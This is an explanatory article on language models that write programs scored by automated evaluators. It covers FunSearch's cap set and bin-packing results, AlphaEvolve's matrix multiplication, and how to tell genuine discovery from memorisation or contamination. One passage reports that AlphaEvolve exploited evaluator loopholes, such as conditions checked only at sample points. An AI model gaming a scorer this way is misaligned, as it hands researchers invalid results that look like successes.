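# Language models that write programs scored by an evaluator: discovery, rediscovery and memorisation

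## How scored program search works, and what counts as rediscovery or memorisation

In scored program search, a large language model writes computer programs, separate code runs each program and gives it a numerical score, and the best programs go back to the model as material for the next attempt. Researchers use it in mathematics, algorithm design and engineering, on problems where a computer can check an answer quickly. It descends from genetic programming, an older technique that improves programs by changing them at random and keeping the better ones, but the language model makes plausible changes instead of random ones.

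Two systems from Google DeepMind made the method widely known. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which found new constructions for an open problem in combinatorics. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applied a more general system of the same name to over 50 open mathematical problems. The system beat the best known construction on about 20 per cent of them and matched it on about 75 per cent.

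The usual outcome is a result that mathematicians already had. Novikov and colleagues point out that many of these constructions are probably impossible to improve, so matching them may be the most any system could achieve. But the language model's training text may contain these constructions. The final score is the same whether the search found a construction independently or the model reproduced it from a published paper.

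### The cycle of writing and scoring

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short chunk such as a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one according to those probabilities, and appends it. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training so that the model predicts a huge collection of existing text, including source code. It writes programs the same way it writes sentences. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same prompt can yield a different program on each try. Because the model only predicts text, a program it writes can look right but be wrong.

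*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluator as deterministic code that runs a program and assigns it a number. For mathematical problems, this code can be very short. For example, if the goal is to find the largest possible graph with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program to generate a graph, checks whether it has the property and returns the graph's size. A person normally writes the evaluator before the run, and it stays fixed from then on.

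A run starts from a description of the problem and a simple initial program, which can be close to useless. Then these steps repeat:

1. The system assembles a prompt from the description and one or more earlier programs, often with their scores.
2. The language model writes a new candidate program, or a set of edits to an old one.
3. The evaluator runs the candidate program and returns a score. Programs that crash, exceed the time limit or break the rules of the problem drop out.
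4. The system stores the program with its score.
5. A selection rule picks the stored programs that will go into the next prompt. It favours high scores but usually keeps some weaker programs in play, since a search that only ever copies its current leader tends to get stuck.

The cycle may repeat thousands of times, or about a million. In most systems, people design the selection rule in advance. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) left selection to the model too. A coding agent, meaning a model that can run code and use tools, queries a database of past attempts and decides which ones to build on. The evaluator still runs on a separate server, out of the agent's reach.

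*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the standard reasons for not simply asking a model for the finished algorithm: nothing in plain text generation verifies the answer, new algorithms are rarely found in one step, and without a score the model has nothing to guide its improvement. Plain sampling, a middle course, means asking the model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. The prompt never changes, so the outcome depends entirely on what the model's parameters already hold. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, contrast this stored knowledge with the knowledge that earlier attempts add to the prompt. The distinction matters for tracing where a result came from, because anyone with the logs can read the prompts but nobody can read the parameters in the same way.

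### The formula, and the problems that fit it

Write p for a program, run(p) for its output and E for the evaluator. The search looks for the program

p* = arg max E(run(p)),

that is, the one whose output scores highest, among all the programs it can try within its budget. Where smaller is better, the evaluator turns the quantity over: a program for a graphics processor can score one divided by its running time. Now let b be the best-known value, the highest score on the problem in the literature before the run. The result counts as a discovery if

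E(run(p)) > b.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, define discovery this way, and add that a larger margin makes the discovery more significant. *CURIO* (2026) calls the same event a new record. Average performance doesn't count, so a model whose programs nearly all fail still succeeds if one of them beats b.

Suitable problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are quick to check. They also need a score with many levels, so that slightly better failures score higher than worse ones. In MAX-SAT, where the task is to satisfy as many of a list of logical conditions as possible, the number of satisfied conditions provides such a score. A proof scored only as right or wrong gives the search much less guidance, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues left theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope for that reason. Novikov and colleagues also excluded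 tasks that need a person to carry out an experiment.

### Why the search is for programs

Searching directly for a mathematical object seems more natural than searching for a program. For example, to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-sided loops, one can start from a random graph and keep adding or removing edges while the score improves. A computer makes such changes far faster than a language model writes a program, and Georgiev and colleagues concede that this older approach is hard to beat when scoring takes little compute.

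Romera-Paredes and colleagues favour searching for programs because highly regular objects, such as the best graph for that problem, have short descriptions in code. Most of the many mediocre graphs on which an edge-by-edge search gets stuck have no short description, so a search among short programs tends to avoid them. In the FunSearch work, a few lines of code generate an object made of more than 200,000 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues loosely compare this approach to a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Short programs also make memorisation harder to rule out, because a model is unlikely to recite 200,000 vectors from its training text but could well reproduce a few lines of code.

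In AlphaEvolve, the candidate program often searches for the object instead of constructing it directly. The program has a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then lead to a search through millions of objects that takes little compute. An object found this way may never have appeared in any text, even if the search procedure came straight from a textbook.

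### A worked example

One example task is to find the largest subset of the numbers 1 to 9 in which no three numbers are equally spaced. {1, 2, 4} is allowed, but {1, 3, 5} is not, because its numbers are each two apart. The evaluator checks every triple in a proposed subset, rejects the subset if any triple is equally spaced, and otherwise returns the number of elements.

Suppose a fixed part of the program goes through the numbers in some order and takes each one unless that would complete an equally spaced triple. The language model writes only the rule for the order. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the same arrangement for the cap set problem, a related puzzle in many dimensions.

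A first candidate program takes the numbers in ascending order. It accepts 1 and 2, rejects 3 because it would complete the evenly spaced triple 1, 2, 3, and accepts 4 and 5. It rejects the remaining numbers for the same reason: 6 would complete 4, 5, 6; 7 would complete 1, 4, 7; 8 would complete 2, 5, 8; and 9 would complete 1, 5, 9. The result is {1, 2, 4, 5}, with a score of 4.

A second candidate program tries the numbers in order of distance from 5, furthest first, and tries the smaller first when two are equally far. It accepts 1, 9, 2 and 8, rejects 3 and 7, accepts 4, and rejects 6 and 5. The resulting set, {1, 2, 4, 8, 9}, scores 5. This is the optimum, because none of the 512 possible subsets passes with six elements.

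The model could have arrived at the second program in several ways. It may have inferred that ascending order crowds the choices together and tried spreading them out. It may have tried orders more or less blindly until one worked, which is quite likely here, since taking the even numbers first and then the odd ones gives the same set. Or the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 9} may have been in its training text, and the model produced an order that yields it. A cruder program could simply put those five numbers first. All of these programs score 5, because E(run(p)) depends only on the output, which is the same in each case. Reading the code would reveal the cruder program, but it would not show which of the other explanations is correct.

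### Discovery, rediscovery, memorisation and contamination

A discovery is a valid result that no person or earlier system had produced. The usual evidence for one is that it beats the best-known value. But that value is only the highest the researchers found, and a paper they missed may already contain the result. Such a paper is prior art, even if no one on the team knew of it. A result can also be new without raising the score. In the example, {1, 3, 4, 8, 9} also scores 5 and is a different solution from {1, 2, 4, 8, 9}. {1, 2, 6, 8, 9} is not really different, because replacing each number x by 10 − x turns it into {1, 2, 4, 8, 9}, which makes the two solutions equivalent up to symmetry.

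Rediscovery means reaching a result that others already knew, by search or reasoning rather than copying. Memorisation means producing a result because it, or a close variant, was in the model's training text. The direct test of whether that text caused the result would be to retrain the model without it and see whether the model still finds the result. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, consider this test for well-known algorithms and reject it as prohibitively expensive, so researchers rely on substitutes.

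Word-for-word agreement with a published answer is not enough to show that a model memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. For ten-token continuations, the model succeeded about 24 per cent as often on passages outside its training text as on passages inside it. It cannot have memorised text it never saw, so it succeeded on those passages because they were predictable. Cooper and colleagues therefore accept a claim of memorisation only when the model gives a passage a higher probability than its results on comparable unseen text would explain. The toy solution is about as short as the continuations in this test, since its five numbers and their commas come to roughly ten tokens.

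Failing to extract a passage from a model also does not show that the passage was absent from its training text. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it. A model could have learned that 5 is the optimum, or that an outside-in order works, without being able to reproduce a single sentence on the subject. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model holds about its particular training set from what it has learned about the process that generated the data. General skill at writing greedy algorithms belongs to the second category, so it isn't memorisation.

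Contamination means that a test problem's answer appears in the training text, the prompt or material the system can look up. A model may still work out the answer to a contaminated problem. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test problems, rewordings with the same meaning, and other problems from the same source. For the toy puzzle, these would be the puzzle itself, a version that uses the term "arithmetic progressions", and the same puzzle for the numbers 1 to 8. Systems that can search the web may also find contaminated material during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades this material, from pages that only identify the test, to the source passage behind a question, to the question with its answer.

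### Four things a model may remember

"The model had seen it before" can mean several things, and they leave very different amounts of work for the search.

| What the model remembers | In the toy example | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| The finished answer | {1, 2, 4, 8, 9} | Write a program that outputs it |
| The method | Take the numbers furthest from the middle first | Apply it to this case |
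| The target value | Five elements are possible | Find a set that reaches it |
| The building blocks | Greedy selection, sorting by a priority | Combine them in a way that works |

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a model forget a theorem by removing its direct statements, paraphrases, the intermediate results that imply it, and any longer chain of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it. Deleting only the finished answer would prove little, because the model could still reconstruct the theorem from what remained. The paper describes this design but reports no experiments.

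A model's success with a method can depend on being able to write the method's name. When Zhao and colleagues blocked models from writing the names of famous algorithms, success on tasks that call for those algorithms fell by 19 to 39 per cent. The distinction between method and answer also depends on the problem. If the task is to invent a fast way of finding shortest paths, for example, the method is the answer.

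The target value can matter a great deal, although it seems the most innocent of the four. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets in a two-dimensional grid with q points on each side, where q is the square of a prime. In such a set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, the system found sets that were smaller than the full grid of q² points by only on the order of q log q. They then ran it again and told it, without suggesting a method, that a saving of about q^(3/2) was possible, which is far more for large q. It immediately found sets with a saving of that order and eventually matched the stated size with several different constructions. A model that had learned the same figure from its training text might get the same help without anyone noticing.

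Remembering known building blocks counts least against a system, since human mathematicians also work from them. *DiscoGen* (2026) examines a formula that an AI agent devised for measuring a language model's errors during training. One component, additive margin softmax, is a published technique from face verification that would generally be undesirable in language modelling, so its use here was unusual. Even if the agent remembered this component, the formula as a whole would not count as memorised under the definitions above.

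### Correct, new, and from where?

Three questions apply to any output, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is whether the output is correct, which the evaluator can establish provided it is sound. Suppose the evaluator in the toy example compared only neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. It would accept {1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8}, because the gaps alternate between 1 and 2, even though 1, 4 and 7 are equally spaced. It would then return a score of 6, which is above the true optimum. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes of this kind, for instance where an evaluator checked a condition only at sample points.

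Deciding whether a result is new requires comparing it with the literature, because checking the mathematics only shows whether it is correct. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that surpassing the best results on established open problems clearly indicates that a finding did not come from the training data. This is a strong argument against recall of a finished answer when specialists have followed the problem closely for years. It is weaker for an obscure problem, where the record may stand only because nobody had looked up an older and better result, which may be in the training data. The argument also doesn't rule out that a record-breaking solution uses an old method or old building blocks.

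The origin of the output is the hardest thing to establish. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) write that a rise in score can reflect new algorithmic structure, retuned constants, a new combination of ideas already in the model, or overfitting to the evaluator. They argue for inspecting the whole record of a run. In their records of 121 runs, about 30 per cent of the lines of code added during the searches were exact copies of lines deleted earlier, which a final score would not show.

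A run's own history is only limited evidence against memorisation, though. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) argues against memorisation because five independent runs began from the same bare program, which lacked a standard refinement for handling untried moves, and ended in different, non-standard formulas. The prompt offered some general suggestions but not the formulas, and one feature of the results appeared nowhere in it. This is good evidence that the model did not copy the formulas from the starting program or the prompt, but much weaker evidence that it did not draw them from its training text, because they are new arrangements of well-known search ideas.

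## FunSearch and the cap set problem

Google DeepMind published FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", in December 2023. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, its results on the cap set problem are the first scientific discovery made with a language model. FunSearch is a good case for testing whether beating a record rules out memorisation, because the earlier records were well documented and the team published the winning programs and how often runs failed.

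### Cap sets and their capacity

The cap set problem extends the toy puzzle about equally spaced numbers to many dimensions. Its vectors are lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, and they add entry by entry modulo 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three different ones add up to the all-zero vector. Three different vectors add up to zero exactly when their entries in every position are either all equal or all different, as with (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Modulo 3, this is the same as being equally spaced.

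The vectors that contain only 0s and 1s always form a cap set, so a cap set in n dimensions can have 2ⁿ vectors. Larger cap sets exist from dimension 3 onwards, but mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Checking every possible set is infeasible in dimension 8, which has 6,561 vectors. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension 8 had 496 vectors.

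Mathematicians are also interested in how fast the maximum grows with the dimension. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a cap set in a higher dimension, and its size is the product of the two sizes. If cₙ is the largest possible size in n dimensions, the growth rate per dimension is therefore

C = sup cₙ^(1/n),

which is called the capacity. (The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that none of these values exceeds.) Any single cap set gives a lower bound on C. For example, the 112 vectors in dimension 6 give 112^(1/6), or about 2.196. Jordan Ellenberg, later a member of the FunSearch team, and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that C is at most 2.756.

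The best lower bounds before FunSearch came from combining several small cap sets using an admissible set. This is another collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2, but here each entry stands for one of three small cap sets, and each vector stands for a product of them. The union of all these products is a cap set if the admissible set obeys certain rules. In the version FunSearch used, written A(n, w), every vector has w non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in any order. The set is full-size, written I(n, w), if it has a vector for every choice of w positions.

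In 2004, Yves Edel used I(10, 5) to prove a bound of 2.2173. Fred Tyrrell raised it by 0.0007, to 2.2180, with I(11, 7) in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022).

### How FunSearch runs

As in the toy example, part of the program is fixed and the language model writes the rest. The fixed part, called the skeleton, tries the vectors in order of priority and skips any that would complete a forbidden triple, so the output is always a valid cap set. The model writes the priority function, which takes a vector and returns a number. The initial version returns 0 for every vector.

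FunSearch keeps its programs in ten separate populations, called islands, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an island at random and selects two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It builds a prompt with the weaker program labelled version 0 and the stronger one version 1. The prompt ends with an empty function, version 2, described as an improved version of version 1.
3. The language model fills in the empty function. The team used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model trained further on code, and did no extra training for these problems.
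4. The evaluator runs the new program, with a limit of 30 seconds for cap sets. Valid programs go back to the same island.
5. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of them with the best program from a surviving island.

The islands let several lines of attack develop independently, and the resets spread good programs between them. To choose programs within an island, FunSearch first groups together those with identical scores on every input. It then picks group i with probability

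pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a parameter called the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the choice on the top groups. T starts at 0.1 and falls steadily until the island has received 30,000 programs, then returns to 0.1 and falls again.

A typical experiment takes about a million samples from the model. The team estimated that an experiment with two million samples from an open-source model would cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud.

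### The new sets

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, 16 more than the previous best-known value. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. In dimensions 3 to 7, it matched the best-known values.

The 512 vectors do not improve the bound on the capacity, because 512^(1/8) is only about 2.181. To improve it, the team applied FunSearch to admissible sets, with a similar greedy skeleton. Three of five runs found a full-size I(12, 7), which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. For comparison, the team ran 1,024 copies of a SAT solver for at least 50 hours each. A SAT solver is a standard program for satisfying lists of logical conditions, and this kind of tool was used for the earlier record. The solver did not find I(12, 7), even with extra constraints that Tyrrell had designed by hand.

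To make the winning program easier to read, the team then ran FunSearch again from that program with a small penalty for every high-priority vector that the skeleton had to reject. The resulting code treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. The researchers checked the admissible set and found that rotating the entries within any group left the set as a whole unchanged. All three full-size sets had this symmetry, although fewer than 1 per cent of possible I(12, 7) sets do.

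This gave the team a much smaller space to search. They rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets, and FunSearch found a full-size I(15, 10), which gives a bound of 2.2194. It then found 237,984 vectors in A(24, 17), about 69 per cent of full size, which gives the final bound of 2.2202. Most of the improvement came after people noticed a pattern in the program and changed the search to exploit it.

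FunSearch also reached a known result on the Shannon capacity of cycle graphs, which concerns communication without errors. Suppose a channel carries seven symbols arranged in a circle, and a receiver may confuse each symbol with its two neighbours. The task is to find as many five-symbol messages as possible that the receiver can always tell apart. The best-known value was 367, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch matched it. The earlier method found a large set in a related graph and then converted it using heuristics (rules of thumb). The FunSearch program works directly on the original problem, with a priority function of about a dozen lines. This difference is evidence that the model did not copy the published procedure, though it could still have learned other methods for the problem. With eleven symbols and four-symbol messages, FunSearch found 754 messages, up from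 a previous best of 748.

### Removing one component at a time

The team used ablation to find out which parts of FunSearch mattered, removing or replacing them one by one. The task was to find the symmetric I(15, 10), which has 3,003 vectors. They ran each variant five times, with about 2.5 million programs per run.

| Variant | Runs that found the full-size set |
|---|---|
| Full method | 2 of 5 |
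| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the initial prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton: the model writes code that lists all the vectors in order | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open-source model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes to the code instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With only five runs each, the difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance. The average size of the sets is more informative, and it fell most when either the skeleton or evolution was removed.

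The variant without evolution is plain sampling, which later studies compare with search on many other problems. If Codey had memorised a priority function for I(15, 10), sampling from the initial prompt millions of times could have extracted it, but never did. This does not rule out memorisation, because the initial prompt contained little that would trigger recall.

For the variant without a language model, the team wrote a list of permitted random changes, such as inserting an arithmetic operation or replacing a variable. They tuned the list so that it could produce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run had stalled at least 240 vectors short of the full set. The language model supplied something that random editing lacked. This may have been general knowledge of how people write code or knowledge of related mathematics, but the experiment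 can't separate the two.

StarCoder never found the full-size set, but its sets were large enough to beat the old bound of 2.2180. The result therefore didn't depend on anything peculiar to Codey's training text, although both models were probably trained on much of the same code.

The best run improved gradually, which also counts against recall of a finished program, since a memorised program would more likely have appeared in a single jump. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, obtained the run's figures from the FunSearch team and reported them in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). The initial function produced a set 1,161 vectors short of full size. The run was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and it reached full size after 1,732,100.

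### Does beating a record rule out memorisation?

Pushmeet Kohli, a member of the FunSearch team, told *Technology Review*, "It's not in the training data—it wasn't even known." This argument holds only if the result is valid and larger than the best-known value, that value was the best anyone had written down, and a result absent from every text cannot have come from memory.

A short program can verify that the 512-vector set is valid. For any two vectors, exactly one third vector would complete a forbidden triple, so the program checks that this third vector is not in the set for any of the 130,816 pairs.

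The record was also genuine, as far as anyone can tell. Ellenberg is a leading expert on the problem, and few people were better placed to know of a larger set. In *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026), Tyrrell, who held the previous record for the capacity, credits FunSearch with improving it. An unnoticed manuscript with a better result is possible but unlikely.

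The last step is weaker because a new result can contain remembered parts. In 1973, Raymond Hill published on the 112-vector cap set in dimension 6, which is known as the Hill cap and appears in textbooks. When the FunSearch team worked out the structure of their 512-vector set, they found it "strikingly similar" to Hill's.

Both sets depend on reflections, the team's term for pairs of mirrored positions with equal entries. The Hill cap consists of 32 vectors without zeros, selected by their number of reflections, and 80 vectors whose three non-zero entries lie in one of ten permitted patterns. The new set has 128 vectors without zeros, also selected by their number of reflections, and 256 vectors whose four non-zero entries lie in one of 24 permitted patterns. It also has 128 vectors with five non-zero entries, which have no counterpart in the Hill cap.

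Codey may have learned about the Hill cap and reused its structure. But the program that FunSearch found only compares entries in mirrored positions, as programmers do to test whether a word is a palindrome, so the model could have learned the comparison from ordinary code. Very large cap sets may also tend to have this kind of structure, in which case any successful search would find something similar. The team wrote out the Hill cap in terms of reflections themselves, after taking that idea from the FunSearch program. This makes it less likely that the model copied a published description directly, but the published experiments do not settle the question.

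The record therefore rules out the possibility that the model had memorised the finished answer or the target value, but it could still have memorised a method or building blocks. The argument does not apply to results that only matched the literature. The model could have memorised both the 112 vectors in dimension 6 and the 367 messages for the seven-symbol channel.

The argument also does not hold for systems built after a record is published. In *X-evolve*, Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) used language models to write programs with adjustable parts, and a separate search to find the best settings. They matched the sizes of the best-known cap sets in dimensions 3 to 8, including 512 vectors in dimension 8. However, they prompted the models to base the score on relationships between mirrored and neighbouring entries. FunSearch had already published the mirrored comparison, and the models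 were recent enough to have been trained on the FunSearch paper. Their 512-vector set is therefore weak evidence of independent rediscovery.

### Davis's criticisms

Davis reviewed FunSearch in January 2024 and thought the excitement about it was unwarranted. In his view, the language model does shallow and repetitive work. It receives two priority functions and writes a third in the same style, with no information about the problem being solved. He concludes that anything about cap sets in its training text is "entirely irrelevant".

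The example prompt in the FunSearch paper begins with the line "Finds large cap sets", and the description of the function also mentions the cap set. If the prompt had not mentioned cap sets, the model would have had no reason to recall anything about them, which would be an excellent argument against memorisation. Davis is right that the prompt leaves out the skeleton, and the team believes that the model "does not use much context about the problem", which is close to his view. None of the ablations tested this belief by removing the problem's name from the prompt.

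Davis also rejects the suggestion that FunSearch succeeds because it favours objects with low Kolmogorov complexity. He points out that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. By the strict definition, this program would be an ideal result, but it would take far too long to run. His objection to the term is fair, but it is weaker against the team's more practical point about short programs and regular objects. Davis doubts that language models prefer short code, but FunSearch doesn't depend on this because its selection rule favours shorter programs.

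Davis would also have liked a more sophisticated skeleton, such as one whose priorities depend on the vectors already chosen. The team had tried this and got no better results. In his talk *FunSearch*, co-author Omar Fawzi (2026) calls the choice of a good skeleton "crucial", which supports Davis's broader point that people supplied much of the solution. Davis gives Ellenberg almost all the credit for recognising the symmetry in the admissible sets, and regards that exchange between mathematician and program as the most interesting part of the project.

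Davis asked whether the FunSearch team had tried reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Alhussein Fawzi, another member of the team, replied by email that they had tried it on the constructions directly, but that it did not scale to large problems. Davis also notes that the paper doesn't mention how many other problems the team attempted. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often FunSearch succeeds on a new problem. The rate of 4 successes in 140 runs applies to only one problem, on which FunSearch was already known to have succeeded.

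He considered FunSearch one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics, a forecast that has not held up. By June 2026, Omar Fawzi could describe the approach as very widely applied, citing the hundreds of mathematical problems on which its successor AlphaEvolve had helped. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, by Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, presents a version of FunSearch for mathematicians without machine learning expertise or powerful computers. They tested it on three problems and report that it sometimes learned principles that carried over to other problems.

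### Bin packing on other data

FunSearch's other main application was online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, first fit, puts each item into the first bin with enough room. Another, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that can still take the item.

The language model started from best fit and wrote functions that score each available bin. Several of these heuristics use the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly. Otherwise they tend to choose a bin that will have more space left over, which avoids small gaps that no later item could fill. On test cases with 100,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, the best heuristic used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while best fit used 3.79 per cent more.

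In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested how well such heuristics work on other data. On 6,064 packing problems from 12 datasets, they compared three FunSearch heuristics, two from a similar system and five designed by people. Best fit had the lowest total excess over all the datasets. Two FunSearch heuristics evolved on the same standard benchmark came second and eighth, though the one that came eighth was the best on one dataset. The FunSearch heuristic evolved on Weibull data used the most excess bins on every dataset, including one drawn from a Weibull distribution with different settings.

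These results are consistent with the original figures, because the FunSearch team claimed improvements only on the distributions they tested. But they show how much a bin packing "record" depends on the data, since a heuristic can be excellent on one dataset and terrible on another. The cap set result has no such dependence, because a 512-vector cap set is always larger than a 496-vector one.

Beating best fit is also weaker evidence of novelty than beating the cap set record. Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had already beaten best fit with genetic programming, by giving the heuristic a memory of past items. A heuristic that beats best fit may therefore not beat everything in the literature, so the argument from records does not apply. The Weibull heuristic offers some different evidence against memorisation. People usually publish heuristics that work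 reasonably well on a range of problems. A formula that fails so badly outside its own test cases looks more like a product of feedback from those cases than something from a textbook.

### The bounds in 2026

The lower bound on the capacity has risen several times since FunSearch.

| Lower bound | Year | Source | Main ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2180 | 2022 | *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* | I(11, 7), found with a SAT solver |
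| 2.2202 | 2023 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues | 237,984 vectors in A(24, 17) |
| 2.2203 | 2025 | Zhai and colleagues | A larger admissible set, in A(27, 19) |
| 2.22175 | 2026 | Eric Naslund | A new construction |
| 2.2292 | 2026 | Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* | Building blocks that need not be cap sets |

Tyrrell expected only small gains from larger admissible sets and did not expect a computer search for more of them to make a significant difference. With the six-dimensional cap sets he used, even a perfect supply of admissible sets could not raise the bound above about 2.233. FunSearch and X-evolve together raised it by 0.0023.

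In June 2026, Hametner and Tyrrell proved that taking products of a single cap set never gives the best possible growth rate. From any cap set A in n dimensions, they construct one in 2nr dimensions with r|A|^(2r−2) vectors, for any whole number r. When r is larger than |A|², the new set has a higher growth rate than A. The improvement is tiny. It would change the record rate of 2.2203 at the 452nd decimal place.

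Lu's bound, from November 2026, is a much larger step. Earlier constructions required the small building blocks to be cap sets. Lu allows seven-dimensional blocks that contain forbidden triples, and adds markings that prevent those triples from combining into a forbidden triple in the full set. Each resulting bound can go back into the construction to produce a slightly better one, and the process settles at 2.2292 after nine rounds. The upper bound is still the one Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved in 2017. In a June 2026 talk, Omar Fawzi still gave FunSearch's 512 vectors as the best construction in dimension 8, and the exact maximum there remains unknown.

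## AlphaEvolve and the multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Readers soon pointed out that two other methods, from 1968 and 1970, need only 48 and 46. AlphaEvolve's method was still new, because it meets a condition that those two do not.

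### What counts as a multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the result C. For example, c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Strassen's method takes seven:

- m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
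- m₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Sums and differences of these products give the result:

- c₁₁ = m₅ + m₄ − m₂ + m₆
- c₁₂ = m₁ + m₂
- c₂₁ = m₃ + m₆
- c₂₂ = m₅ + m₇ + m₁ − m₃

The count leaves out additions and multiplications by fixed constants, because they matter less for large matrices. Strassen's formulas still work if a large matrix is cut into a 2 × 2 grid of blocks and the blocks take the place of numbers. Adding two blocks takes little computation, but multiplying them is itself a matrix multiplication, to which the same formulas apply. For 4 × 4 matrices, the method needs seven multiplications of 2 × 2 blocks, each of which needs seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

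Every doubling of the size multiplies Strassen's count by 7, so two n × n matrices take about n^(log₂ 7) multiplications. A method that needs 48 for 4 × 4 matrices works on a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and multiplies the count by 48 for every fourfold increase in size. The two exponents are

log₄ 49 = log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807 and log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792.

The method uses 2 per cent fewer multiplications for a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices and about 12 per cent fewer for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, where it is applied recursively at six levels.

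Mathematicians write such a method as a decomposition of a tensor, here a three-dimensional table showing which products of entries contribute to each entry of the result. Each term of the decomposition stands for one multiplication, and the smallest possible number of terms is the tensor's rank. For 4 × 4 matrices the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, and a decomposition is correct if its terms add up to the right value for every entry. A computer can check this exactly in a moment, so the problem suits scored program search. Finding a short decomposition is very hard. When Novikov and colleagues wrote their white paper on AlphaEvolve, nobody knew the rank even for 3 × 3 matrices.

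### AlphaEvolve step by step

The user supplies an evaluator and an initial program, and marks the parts of the program that the system may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It assembles a prompt from a parent program, several other stored programs and their scores. Users can add background such as equations, code or whole research papers. The language model can also write some of the instructions itself, and the system evolves these in a separate database.
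2. It sends the prompt to one of two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies a large number of ideas. Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but occasionally makes a better suggestion.
3. The model replies with edits, each of which quotes a block of existing code and gives its replacement. If the code is short, the model can rewrite all of it.
4. The evaluator tests the new program in stages. It starts with small or easy cases, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones. A single program can use about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, and can receive several scores.
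5. The program goes into a database that combines islands, as in FunSearch, with an approach called MAP-elites, which keeps the best program of each of several types instead of only the best overall.

FunSearch changed a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. AlphaEvolve also needs thousands of samples from the language model, compared with millions for FunSearch. According to the white paper, FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve does better with stronger ones.

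These changes make memorisation harder to rule out. FunSearch used a fairly small model and prompted it with little besides earlier programs. AlphaEvolve uses large general models trained on far more text, and its prompts can include the relevant literature.

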